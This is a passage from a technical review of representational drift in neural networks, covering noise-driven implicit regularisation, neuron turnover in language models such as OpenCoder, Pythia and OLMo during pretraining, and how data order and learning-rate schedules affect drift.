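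R(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇h(xᵢ, θ)‖²,

where N is the number of training examples, h is the network's output and ∇h is its gradient with respect to the parameters θ. A low R means that small parameter changes have little effect on the outputs. This is called implicit regularisation, because training favours certain solutions even though the loss has no term that rewards them.

Blanc and colleagues trained small networks to fit a curve through 12 points. Without label noise, the networks stopped at irregular curves that depended on their starting weights. With label noise, they moved toward curves made of straight segments between the points. The training error stayed at zero throughout this movement, while the outputs between the training points changed. In another experiment, on recovering a matrix from measurements, the error on new data reached zero long after the training error did. By the strict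 definition, this is learning rather than drift, because performance on new data was still improving.

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) extended the mathematics to other kinds of noise. With a small learning rate η, a network gets close to the manifold in about 1/η steps and takes about 1/η² steps to move a substantial distance along it. Ignoring constants, a learning rate of 0.01 means 100 steps to get close and 10,000 to move along it. Noise that is equally strong in all directions produces a random walk and a pull towards flatter regions, while label noise produces only the pull. Whether a network wanders can therefore depend on the noise as well as on the manifold.

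Besides flatness, unequal gradient noise between weights can also explain directed movement. If a unit has incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, its contribution to the output depends only on the product ab, so doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a. If a = 4 and b = 1, sampling noise is therefore much stronger in b, which makes b² grow relative to a² until the two weights are balanced. Without noise, gradient descent would keep a² − b² constant in the limit of very small steps.

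Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that a broad class of symmetries like this one generally has a single balance point, and that noise drives the network to it. Rotations are outside this class, which is consistent with the free rotation in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) gives a more general theory in which stochastic training breaks continuous symmetries but preserves discrete ones, such as swapping two hidden units.

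### Sparser networks and sparser neural activity

Ratzon and colleagues looked for directed drift in the network introduced earlier, which predicts what an agent will see as it walks down a corridor. They added noise to the parameter updates and kept training long after the loss had levelled off. The share of hidden units that responded to any input slowly fell, while the responses of the remaining units became more informative about the agent's position.

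The theory explains why units went silent. Small changes to a silent unit's weights have no effect, so each silent unit makes the loss flatter.

They then ran 1,151 simulations with different tasks, activation functions, learning rules and noise. Nearly all converged quickly and then moved slowly in a consistent direction while loss stayed low. Changing the noise strength altered the speed of this movement by orders of magnitude but didn't affect the final sparsity, except in runs that were too slow to finish. Without noise, ordinary gradient descent produced no further change after convergence, which is good evidence that noise drives the movement. The Adam optimiser made the networks sparser even without added noise, perhaps because its rescaling of steps acts as noise.

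Label noise silenced fewer units, but activity still became sparser. Silent units therefore don't reliably indicate directed drift in every network, and Ratzon and colleagues expect other architectures to show different changes.

"Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization" divides training into three overlapping phases. The network first learns the task, then drifts towards flatter solutions, and finally wanders at random among the flattest ones. The paper also reports a rerun of a Hebbian model that Qin and colleagues used in 2023 to study random drift. In the rerun, sparsity increased for a period before the stage that the original study had examined.

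Ratzon and colleagues looked for the directed phase in animals by analysing four datasets from different laboratories. All the recordings came from CA1, a part of the hippocampus with many place cells, which respond when an animal is in a particular location. The fraction of place cells fell over time in three of the datasets, and the number of active cells fell in the fourth. In all four, the average cell's activity became more informative about location. In one set of recordings lasting up to 11 days, the fraction of place cells fell by about 5 percent of its initial value per day.

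Three of the experiments began in a new environment, and the fourth after three to five days of familiarisation. In a fifth experiment, which began after six to nine days of familiarisation, both measures stayed constant. The three phases predict this pattern, but the experiments also differed in their arenas, recording methods and session lengths. A referee of the paper by Ratzon and colleagues found the evidence persuasive for artificial networks but suggested a more detailed analysis of the neural data, including the widths of the areas where place cells respond. The recordings show a trend that implicit regularisation would produce, but they don't show that it was the cause.

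### Telling random drift from directed drift

The random account applies when all the solutions a network can easily reach are equivalent. This can be true from the start, as with rotations under weight decay, or only after directed drift has ended. The directed account applies when these solutions differ in flatness or balance and enough noise remains to move the network between them.

The learning rate, η, helps to separate the two phases. Directed drift takes about 1/η² steps to become substantial, while the rotation in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network takes about 1/η³. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 10,000 steps compared with a million, ignoring other factors such as weight decay.

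| Observation | Random drift | Directed drift |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, flatness or balance of weights | Fluctuates around a constant level | At least one changes steadily, then levels off |
| Runs continued from one checkpoint with different random examples | Spread out in no common direction | Move the same way on average |
| Mean squared distance after twice as many steps, while distances are small | Doubles | Quadruples |
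| Effect of halving the learning rate | Squared angle per step falls eightfold in the linear network | Distance per step falls fourfold |

Continuing several runs from the same checkpoint is probably the best test for directed drift, because a shared direction of movement would show up in the average of the runs. Tracking only sparsity could miss directed drift that changes something else. The loss also has to be flat, because otherwise the shared movement could be further learning.

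Random drift can change the geometry of a representation without affecting performance, so a change in geometry doesn't settle why the representation is moving. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, studied networks whose hidden units output zero when their summed input is negative. In their simplest example, four units have preferred directions spaced evenly around a circle. Turning all four directions by an angle φ preserves the information in the hidden layer. But the similarity between the representations of two inputs at right angles is sin φ cos φ, which varies between 0 and ½. A measure such as CKA can therefore fall even though the network is equally good at its task. The effect shrinks as more units cover the circle evenly.

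Both kinds of drift can occur in a single run. When Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth kept training an autoencoder with 15 hidden units under strong sampling noise, the units' weights gradually lined up along four directions. After this directed change, the four directions kept turning together, and the similarities between representations kept changing. With less noise, the weights did not line up in this way.

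Neither derivation covers a network whose loss is still falling slowly, as it often is in large language models. In the one language-model layer that Wilam measured, the weights moved less than they would in a free random walk.

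## Do language models drift during pretraining?

At least one language model drifts during pretraining by the strict definition. Wilam tracked OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model, through two trillion tokens of pretraining. The neurons that responded most to each piece of Python grammar kept changing long after the model had learned to predict the tokens the grammar requires. Studies of other language models have found similar turnover in some components and lasting stability in others.

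### A task the model finishes early

A language model's overall loss usually keeps falling throughout pretraining, so testing for drift requires a narrower task that the model finishes learning early. Python grammar provides several, such as predicting the colon that must follow "for x in y".

Wilam examined 35 checkpoints saved between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion tokens, all at the same constant learning rate. For each of the 169 constructs, Wilam tracked its carriers, the 5 percent of neurons (7,373) that respond most to it. The results about behaviour come from only 16 constructs, because only those have marked positions where the grammar dictates or narrows down the next token. Before examining the checkpoints, Wilam predicted in writing that most constructs' carriers would eventually stop changing.

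The 16 constructs gave 24 loss curves. In the first 4 percent of training, up to 84 billion tokens, the loss fell in 15 curves, stayed flat in 6 and rose in 3. Over the remaining 96 percent, the loss stayed flat in 20 curves and rose in 4.

Where the grammar allows only one token, the loss was about 0.09 nats, which means the model gave the correct token a typical probability of e^(−0.09), or 91 percent. Where several continuations are possible after "for x", the loss was 0.55 to 0.59 nats. A model that predicted each continuation at its frequency in the test prompts would have a loss of 0.571 nats, so there was almost nothing left to learn. But a flat loss doesn't always mean that learning is complete. For later uses of a variable's name, the loss levelled off at about 2.5 nats, far above the lowest possible value.

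### Behaviour, reliance and membership

At 4.19 billion tokens, removing the carriers raised the loss by a median of 0.06 nats more than removing random sets of the same size. The difference was 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of pretraining. An extra 0.40 nats of loss multiplies the probability of the correct token by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67.

Wilam concludes that reliance grew throughout training while behaviour stayed flat. The growth after 84 billion tokens is less certain than the growth before it, because the 95 percent intervals for the last two figures, 0.03 to 0.66 and 0.10 to 0.70, overlap almost completely. At both of those checkpoints, 8 of the 16 carrier sets did more damage than all 320 random sets, compared with 2 at the first checkpoint.

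The membership of all 169 carrier sets was still changing at the last checkpoint, so Wilam's prediction was wrong. Late in training, about 30 percent of a construct's carriers, or about 2,200 neurons, changed over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, beyond the 16 percent that prompt noise explains.

Wilam added artificial settling to the measured curves to test whether the method would have detected the carriers settling. The method detected 99 percent of abrupt stops between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and nearly all gradual stops up to about 500 billion. It detected none of the gradual stops at 1 trillion tokens or later, so the carriers could have been slowly settling near the end.

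By the end of training, only 14 percent of the neurons identified as carriers at 84 billion tokens were still in the current set. Removing the old set from the final model raised the loss by a median of 0.14 nats more than removing a random set (interval −0.01 to 0.42). Removing the old set raised the loss by 0.28 nats less than removing the current set. Wilam concludes that whichever neurons are in the current set carry the function, and that the old set can't be distinguished from a random one.

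That holds for the group as a whole, but perhaps not for every construct. In 4 of the 14 constructs with an old set to test, removing the old set did more damage than removing any of the 320 random sets. For each construct, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 321. Some old carriers probably still mattered, perhaps because they were among the 14 percent that remained.

### Neurons that leave and return

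Neurons often left a carrier set and came back. Wilam counted about 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, and in 57 percent of them the neuron later returned. Only 17 percent of comparable neurons that were outside the set at the same time later entered it. The median absence was 10,000 steps. In 92.5 percent of departures the response fell by more than the noise, so neurons hovering around the 5 percent cutoff don't explain this pattern.

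Earlier sets of neurons never re-formed. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the set at each checkpoint was most similar to the set at a neighbouring checkpoint, as expected if membership kept drifting. If the network had been switching among a few fixed sets, some later sets would have closely matched much earlier ones. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can represent a construct, with a changing subset active at any one time.

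The change also kept slowing. Over intervals of 50,000 to 100,000 steps, turnover beyond the noise fell from 53 percent at 84 billion tokens to 35 percent at the end. The slowdown did not depend on the 5 percent cutoff. Wilam tried six cutoffs, which gave sets of 744 to 14,424 neurons. None of the sets settled, and the relative rate of change was about the same across cutoffs.

The weights in layer 12, the only layer Wilam measured, slowed in a similar way. Wilam assumed an optimiser like Adam, which moves each weight by about the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps were independent, each weight would be about η√D from its starting point after D steps, or 0.047 for η = 0.0003 and D = 25,000. The measured movement over 20,000 to 30,000 steps was 65 percent of η√D early in training and 30 percent late in training. In this example, 30 percent is about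 0.014.

Successive steps therefore increasingly cancelled one another, a pattern Wilam calls a confined walk. Even so, the overall size of the layer's three weight matrices grew by 81 to 89 percent during the same period.

Some of the change had a clear direction, with carriers coming to depend less on the particular token and more on its grammatical role. For example, the word "for" is a different token when it is indented. At the first checkpoint, the carriers for the two tokens had 44 percent of the maximum overlap that prompt noise allows, and by the end they had 59 percent. Overlap rose for all twelve constructs with such a pair of tokens. Over the same period, about 80 percent of pairs of constructs came to share fewer carriers.

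The learning rate fell in the separate annealing branch, which ran from 1.57 to 1.67 trillion tokens. There, the carriers for all 169 constructs changed more slowly over equal numbers of steps. Diffusion theory predicts this slowdown when the learning rate falls, but the mix of training data changed at the same time, so either change could be responsible. The loss also fell below its earlier plateau in 7 of 23 curves, so that plateau was not always the lowest loss the model could reach.

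### Five possible causes

Wilam compares five explanations for why the carriers keep changing. Most of the evidence comes from analyses designed after the main results were known, so the comparison is exploratory.

One explanation for the drift is free diffusion, in which gradient noise moves the weights at random in directions that don't affect the loss. The weights did move partly at random, which supports this explanation. But free diffusion at a constant learning rate should continue at a steady speed, and both the carriers and the weights slowed down.

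The theory of two-layer networks also predicts that frequent inputs drift less, but Wilam found no sign of this. Across 19 early checkpoints, the median rank correlation between a construct's frequency and the share of carriers it kept was −0.07, where the theory predicts a positive value. A pilot study of 30 constructs had found a correlation of +0.54, but it disappeared in the full set. Wilam estimated frequencies from a public collection of Python files because OpenCoder's training data isn't public. Still, the result is good evidence that the two-layer theory doesn't apply unchanged to a language model.

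A construct could also lose its carriers because other constructs take over those neurons as the model learns new things. Carriers did turn over slightly more when other constructs' sets of carriers grew more, but the correlation was only 0.09. If this explanation were right, neurons shared by many constructs should turn over most often, but they turned over least. Turnover also did not track how quickly a layer ran out of unused neurons. Wilam considers the support for this explanation weak.

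Branching, an idea from Nick Cammarata's work on vision models, is the more specific hypothesis that a neuron begins to respond to related constructs as its response to the original one weakens. Wilam's apparent evidence for branching came from the prompts. Neurons leaving one construct's set moved towards constructs with a token in common 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as expected. But "range", for example, appeared in the prompts that used "for" as a loop and not in the comparison prompts, so neurons that respond to "range" seemed to respond to "for". Without pairs like "for" and "range", the ratio fell below 1.

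Wilam thinks the best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can implement the same function, and training moves among them. This fits the stable loss, the returning neurons and the confined walk, and Wilam lists no evidence against it. However, it explains only how the neurons carrying a function can change without harming performance. It doesn't explain what moves the network, which could be gradient noise, or why the movement slows. Wilam combines this explanation with diffusion, proposing that noise moves the weights within a region of equivalent solutions that narrows over training.

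Weight decay is harder to assess because OpenCoder's developers did not publish their optimiser settings. At the training software's default setting, decay would account for only a small part of each step, and the weights grew overall. Wilam doesn't name weight decay as a cause of the drift but can't rule out that it contributed.

Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. This would remove the confound in the annealing branch, but it might not fully separate noise from new learning, because the learning rate also affects how much the model learns.

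The evidence so far comes from one model, one training run and one learning-rate schedule, tested on artificial Python prompts. For the other 153 constructs, Wilam measured the carriers but not the behaviour, so turnover in those carriers counts as drift only if the model's performance on the constructs was also stable. The checkpoints also start too late to show the carriers forming, because by the first one, at 4.19 billion tokens, responses to 167 of the 169 constructs were already heavily concentrated in 5 percent of the neurons.

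### A grammar circuit that shrinks and moves

The closest parallel is *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), which follows one circuit through training. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task. This one makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the key to the cabinet is" and "the keys to the cabinet are". The study covers Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M that started from different random seeds.

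The models learned agreement by step 2,000, less than 2 percent of the way through training. Pythia-1B's performance was roughly stable after that. It chose the right verb for both sentences of a pair 99.0 percent of the time at step 2,000 and 94.8 percent at the end, while its average preference for the correct verb, in log probability, rose slightly from 3.21 to 3.48.

Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons active at the subject by their estimated effect on the verb. They looked for the smallest top-ranked group that accounted for at least half of the model's agreement behaviour, both when they replaced the group's activations with average values and when they swapped in activations from the other sentence of the pair.

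| Training step in Pythia-1B | Neurons in the group | Shared with the previous group |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | – |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 |

Most of the original neurons dropped out, but the few dozen that remained after step 8,000 largely persisted. The attention heads that carry the information from the subject to the verb changed more. At step 2,000, the most important head was in layer 15 and scored 49 percent on the same kind of test. By the end of training, its score had fallen to 4 percent, while that of a head in layer 13 had risen from almost nothing to 67 percent. As the leading head changed, many of the same neurons came to send their information by a different route.

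The leading head also changed in six of the ten smaller models, and the top three changed in all ten. Two of these runs had spikes in the training loss. Their neuron groups grew again after the spikes but had almost no neurons in common with the earlier groups. One grew from 12 neurons to 30 without keeping any of the original 12. Whether a core group persists may therefore depend on training going smoothly.

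### Facts, semantic roles and neurons shared across models

In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 906 simple facts and associations, such as which country a capital belongs to. They scored each neuron by how much its output raised the log probability of the right answer, then measured the Jaccard overlap between the top 1 percent of neurons at successive checkpoints. Jaccard overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard overlap of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their neurons.

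In OLMo-7B, the Jaccard overlap between successive sets of top feed-forward neurons peaked at 10.2 percent, which means the sets shared about 19 percent of their members. Late in training, at step 600,000, the overlap had fallen to 4.9 percent, so over 90 percent of the top neurons changed between checkpoints. Random sets would have an overlap of about 0.5 percent. Some of the turnover may be noise from the choice of prompts, since Wang and colleagues did not measure how much that choice affects the list. The model may also have still been learning some of the facts, so the turnover isn't necessarily drift in the strict sense.

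OLMo-7B's top neurons kept changing, but the model relied heavily on the current ones. Removing them reduced its success rate on the facts by 96 percent.

In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, the overlap rose to 44.2 percent by step 1.2 million, so about 61 percent of the top neurons carried over between late checkpoints. Removing them reduced the model's success rate by only 35 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture, but OLMoE also trained on a different mix of data and for twice as many steps.

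*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) also examined OLMo-7B. It found signs that some attention heads take on new roles during training while feed-forward networks behave more stably. This can be reconciled with the turnover of feed-forward neurons if a layer keeps its general role while the neurons inside it change.

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, studied Pythia-1B at a coarser level, treating each attention head and each feed-forward layer as one component. They tested whether the model could continue "The courier delivered the package to the" with a destination, such as "office", and "The courier delivered the package with the" with an instrument, such as "truck". They then identified the 20 most important components for each semantic role at each checkpoint. They counted a set as stable if, from then on, each checkpoint's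 set shared at least 15 of its 20 components with the next checkpoint's, a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.6.

By this rule, the sets for instrument and location were stable by step 128, the set for time by step 5,000, and the set for beneficiary (the person who benefits) only by step 50,000. Even after the sets stabilized, the importance of individual components and connections kept shifting until training ended at step 143,000. The share of the model's performance that each circuit could account for also rose and fell, especially for beneficiary.

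*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of persistence. It compares five GPT-2 Small models, trained from different random starts, at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. It calls a neuron universal if its activations correlate unusually strongly with those of a neuron in another model. About 5 percent of neurons passed this test, and more than 80 percent of those passed it again at later checkpoints (over 90 percent in the last two layers).

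Independent training runs converged on these neurons, so they are probably among the neurons least free to vary. The test also doesn't directly compare a neuron with itself at an earlier point in training. A neuron could start responding to something different and still count as persistent, as long as it matched a neuron in another model both times. Nandan and colleagues mention "gradual representational drift" because slightly fewer neurons stayed universal over the longer interval, but they did not test whether performance had stayed the same.

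### How a network can persist and turn over at once

| Study | More stable | Less stable |
|---|---|---|
| Wilam | Loss at grammar positions, and the pool to which neurons return | The 7,373 neurons that respond most |
| Yao and colleagues | A few dozen neurons, after an early decline from hundreds | The heads that carry number information |
| Wang and colleagues | The top 1 percent of neurons in OLMoE | The top 1 percent of neurons in OLMo-7B |
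| Aljaafari and colleagues | The top 20 heads and layers | The importance of components and connections |
| Nandan and colleagues | Neurons that match ones in other models | The other 95 percent or so, which they did not follow |

Size explains part of the difference. Each feed-forward layer in Pythia-1B has 8,192 hidden neurons, so a layer can stay among the 20 most important components even if many of the neurons that make it important are replaced by others. Most of a large set can also change while a small core persists. If all 30 core neurons stay in a set of 7,000 and the rest are replaced, only 0.4 percent of the set carries over.

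Wilam's results don't rule out such a core, because the smallest carrier sets had 744 neurons, 24 times as many as the final group in Pythia-1B.

How a study selects neurons also affects how much turnover it finds. Wilam chose carriers by how strongly they responded to a construct, while Yao and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the prediction, and a neuron can respond strongly without affecting the prediction that follows. But this difference can't fully explain the results, because Wang and colleagues also scored neurons by their effect on the answer and still found rapid turnover in OLMo-7B. Their sets had about 3,500 neurons and covered many kinds of facts, so set size and task variety may both have contributed. Nobody has yet applied all these measures to the same behaviour in one model.

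As Yao and colleagues note, Tigges and colleagues (2024) studied four tasks in Pythia models and found that the algorithm stayed the same as a circuit's components and size changed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that even at a single checkpoint, different inputs can lead a researcher to structurally different circuits for the same computation. Two checkpoints can therefore yield different circuits even if the algorithm hasn't changed.

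Sometimes the method a model uses for a task changes during pretraining. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a trained Pythia model favours "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a period early in training when Pythia models preferred the repeated name, "John", even as their overall loss kept falling. In the 160-million-parameter model, the attention head that later suppresses the repeated name did little to suppress it during this period. This is learning rather than drift, because the model's answers changed. But it would be wrong to explain the earlier model's behaviour using the finished model's circuit.

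## Does i.i.d. sampling prevent drift?

I.i.d. sampling does not prevent drift. It removes only one cause of representational change, a shift in the objective. A network trained on independent samples from one fixed distribution can still change its representations as it learns, and noise can still move it between equally good solutions.

### The three parts of an update

Let L₀ be the expected loss on the data distribution at the start of training, and L_t the expected loss on the distribution at step t. Let g_t be the gradient for the batch of examples at that step. One step of stochastic gradient descent is then

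θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η[∇L₀(θ_t) + ξ_t + b_t],

where ξ_t = g_t − ∇L_t(θ_t) and b_t = ∇L_t(θ_t) − ∇L₀(θ_t). The three parts add up to g_t, so this is the ordinary update written in a longer way.

∇L₀ is the gradient of a fixed expected loss, and it drives learning. ξ_t is sampling noise, the difference between the current batch's gradient and the average gradient over the current distribution. If each batch is independent of the earlier ones, ξ_t averages to zero regardless of what the network has already seen. b_t is an additional term that appears only when the distribution has changed.

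Under i.i.d. sampling, L_t equals L₀ at every step, so b_t, the pull towards a new objective, is zero. But the gradient ∇L₀ keeps changing the representations as long as the loss can fall, and the noise ξ_t keeps disturbing the weights after that.

I.i.d. sampling does not prevent drift. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov assumed i.i.d. data when they derived the slow rotation in two-layer networks, and Pashakhanloo assumed an unchanging distribution when extending the theory to other networks and learning rules.

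Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, split the error of gradient descent in a similar way. They studied a loss with a single minimum that moves by about Δ per step. After many steps, the average squared distance between the parameters and the minimum is at most roughly

ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))²,

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and μ is the lowest curvature of the loss. If μ and σ are 1 and Δ is 0.001, a learning rate of 0.1 gives 0.1 from noise and 0.0001 from the moving minimum. A learning rate of 0.001 gives 0.001 from noise and 1 from the moving minimum, because the parameters can't keep up. I.i.d. sampling sets Δ to zero and leaves the noise. (The "drift" in their title is the movement of the data distribution, and a loss with a single minimum has no solution manifold to wander along.)

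### Training without sampling noise

Full-batch training computes the gradient over the whole dataset at every step. If L₀ is the loss on that dataset, then ξ_t and b_t are both zero, so the weights stop moving once ∇L₀ is zero. In simulations by Ratzon and colleagues, the weights stopped moving after convergence under ordinary gradient descent without noise. But there are at least three ways for the weights to keep moving.

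The loss may have no minimum, so training can keep changing the weights indefinitely. Suppose a classifier with a single weight w has the loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) and gives the right answer whenever w is positive. The gradient, −1/(1 + e^w), is never zero. Starting from w = 0, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 brings w to about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. Accuracy is perfect after the first step, so the later growth in w counts as drift if performance is measured by accuracy, but as learning if it is measured by loss.

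Weight decay can also change activations that don't affect the output. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, decay can keep shrinking its incoming weights, so its responses weaken while the network's predictions stay the same.

Finally, steps can be too large for the curvature of the loss. In the earlier example with L = (xy)², a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies y by 1 − 0.2x² at each step. At x = 3.3 this factor is −1.18, so y overshoots zero by a little more each time while x shrinks. Once x falls below √10 (about 3.16), the overshoots get smaller and the parameters settle in a flatter part of the valley. The loss rises temporarily but ends near zero again, and the move requires no noise.

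### When examples are not independent

Independence and identical distribution can fail separately. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and trains on two conflicting examples with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². The average loss is lowest at w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves w a tenth of the way towards 1 or −1.

| Order of the two examples | Long-run behaviour of w |
|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses | Varies around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.23 |
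| Strict alternation | Switches between −0.05 and 0.05 |
| Blocks of 50 | Swings between −0.99 and 0.99 |

In the long run, i.i.d., alternating and blocked orders all use the two examples equally often. If a coin toss decides which example comes first in an alternating or blocked sequence, each example also has an even chance of appearing at every step. But the steps in these sequences are not independent, because earlier examples help to predict the next one, so ξ_t no longer averages zero given the past. Under alternation, each push largely cancels the previous one, while a block pushes the weights the same way 50 times in a row. Dependence can therefore make the weights move less or more than they would under i.i.d. sampling.

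### When the distribution changes

If every draw is independent but the probability of the example that favours w = 1 rises from 50 to 90 percent, the best value of w moves from 0 to 0.8. Here b_t is −0.8, which adds 0.08 to w at each step, and w rises until ∇L₀ balances b_t. Starting from 0, w averages 0.52 after 10 steps and 0.80 after 50. The expected loss on the original mixture rises from 0.50 to 0.82, so by the strict definition this is forgetting rather than drift.

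The pull exists because no single set of parameters suits every example. If one did, changing the proportions of the examples would leave b_t at zero for those parameters, but it could still change the noise. In Pashakhanloo's networks, for example, drift speeds up when the irrelevant inputs vary more, even when the best solutions stay the same.

The distinction also depends on what an observer knows. Someone who knows when each block of 50 begins could describe the blocks as a series of changes in the distribution, even though the network receives the same examples either way.

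### How close is real pretraining to i.i.d.?

Pretraining data can be fairly close to i.i.d. at the document level during the main stage, but it usually isn't across the whole run, because developers change the data mixture near the end.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how a family of open language models was trained. The main stage was one pass through 5.93 trillion tokens, about 76 percent of them from web pages. The models then trained on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code, questions and instructions, and finally on data that included long documents (50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model). The main stage accounts for about 97.5 percent of that model's training tokens. The developers saved structured task data, such as questions with answers, for the later stages.

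The previous generation had a similar plan. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model used 3.90 trillion of its 4.05 trillion tokens in the main stage, then moved to a smaller mixture of high-quality text. These departures from i.i.d. sampling are small by token count, but they come at the end of training, so no later training can undo their effects.

A single pass also samples without replacement. The mixture for Olmo 3 had about 3.87 billion documents, counting repeats, so drawing one document hardly changes the odds for the next. Over a full pass, though, drawing 3.87 billion times with replacement would miss about 37 percent of the documents, while a shuffled pass includes each one exactly once.

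A model can see some documents more than once in "one pass" of training. The developers first removed exact copies, which made up 67 percent of the filtered web documents, and then near-copies and repeated passages. They later deliberately repeated some of the better material, with a limit of roughly four to seven repetitions for any domain. In the final mixture, 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages became 152 billion. Duplicates alone don't make sampling non-i.i.d., because they only give some documents more weight, but they do make memorisation more useful.

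Tokens are much less independent of one another than documents are. Olmo 3's average document has about 1,500 tokens, so a batch of 4 million tokens contains text from only about 2,600 documents. *Optimizing Packing and Shuffling Strategies for Enhanced Performance in Generative Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) explains that developers usually join documents, cut the result into chunks of fixed length and shuffle the chunks. This can separate parts of one document and put unrelated documents side by side.

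Shuffling can fail too. Marin, an open project, used a linear congruential rule to shuffle the data for its 32-billion-parameter model and found problems with the shuffle. A rule of this type sends position i to (ai + c) mod N, so neighbouring positions always end up the same distance apart, wrapping around at the end of the list. The developers switched to a more thorough method for the final part of training.

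### Why the learning rate matters even when the data does not change

The learning rate, η, multiplies all three parts of the update, so changing it alters drift even when the data are perfectly i.i.d. In the two-layer theory, drift per step is proportional to η³. Olmo 3's learning rate followed a cosine curve from its peak down to a tenth of the peak. If the cubic rule held for a simple cosine curve like this, the mean squared rotation in the last tenth of training would be about 1/800 of that in the first tenth. Language models may not follow this rule, but even a weaker dependence on η could make representations look settled only because the steps have become smaller.

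A lower learning rate can also restart learning. When a coin toss chooses between the two conflicting examples at each step, the variance of w is η/(2 − η), so cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the variance from 0.053 to 0.005. The average loss falls because w stays closer to its best value.

The schedule may also affect where the network ends up. Yano et al. (2026), in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that schedules with decay led to sharper minima, while training without decay preserved flatter ones. We would expect this if noise pushes networks towards flat regions, but it doesn't prove that noise was responsible.

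None of this explains the slowdown Wilam found in the main run of the code model, where the learning rate was constant.

### Experiments on the order of data

The order of training examples affects the final weights even when that order is random. In the coin-toss example, the latest example contributes 0.1 times its target to w, while one from 20 steps earlier contributes only 0.012 times its target. *Straight to Zero* (2025) tested finished language models on their own training batches, in the original order. Models with a constant learning rate, or one that fell only to a tenth of its peak, fitted the final batches especially closely. A model whose learning rate fell to zero most closely fitted batches from slightly before the end.

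*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) then used this kind of curve to decide where to put good data. Each model received the same high-quality data in a different tenth of training. Final validation loss was best when the data came at the curve's lowest point, which was not always at the end of training.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, varied both the data order and the learning rate. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted from lowest to highest quality. With a constant learning rate and an average of the last six checkpoints, sorting raised the mean benchmark score from 49.94 to 50.95. With a learning rate that stayed constant and then fell almost to zero, sorting lowered the score from 50.56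 to 50.34. They attribute this to the best data arriving when the steps were too small for the models to learn much from it.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports the same interaction in a larger set of experiments, with more than 250 runs. One model with 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on 21 billion more, with a fixed share of mathematics. Mixing the mathematics with web text over a longer stretch gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this second period, but saving all the mathematics for the end was better when the learning rate was constant. In both cases b_t comes from the same mathematical text, but the learning rate determines how far b_t moves the weights.

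These experiments measured losses and benchmark scores, not how far representations moved. Three others looked inside the networks.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on the same 2,048-token samples, either in random order or sorted by linguistic measures such as verb variety. The runs used 300 billion tokens and models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. They fitted a statistical model to 14 weight measurements from the smallest networks and found the same sequence of training phases under every order, although the time spent in each phase differed.

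Elgaar and Amiri found that training could be less steady with random order than with sorted order. In models with up to 70 million parameters, the gradient noise scale (the total variance of the gradient divided by the squared length of its average) tended to be higher for random order. In the smaller models, the loss under random order also rose again late in training. But sorting changed the data mixture over time, with one order putting more code early and more web text late, so the results don't separate the effect of dependence between samples from the effect of a changing distribution.

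Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles, taking ten gradient steps on each before moving to the next. They repeated the articles five times, either in a fixed order or reshuffled each time. Under the fixed order, the model began to recover what it had forgotten about an article before seeing it again. On the second pass, the loss on the first article peaked around article 60. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. The model showed no such recovery under reshuffling.

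In a related comparison over passes two to five, the average loss on each article just before training on it was 1.03 for the fixed order and 1.51 for the reshuffled one. The last layer's weights followed a spiral that made one turn per pass. In a 410-million-parameter model, the activations for the first article also changed less with each pass under the fixed order. But both orders included ten consecutive steps on one article, so neither was close to i.i.d. Yang and colleagues also did not report the same activation measurements for reshuffled training.

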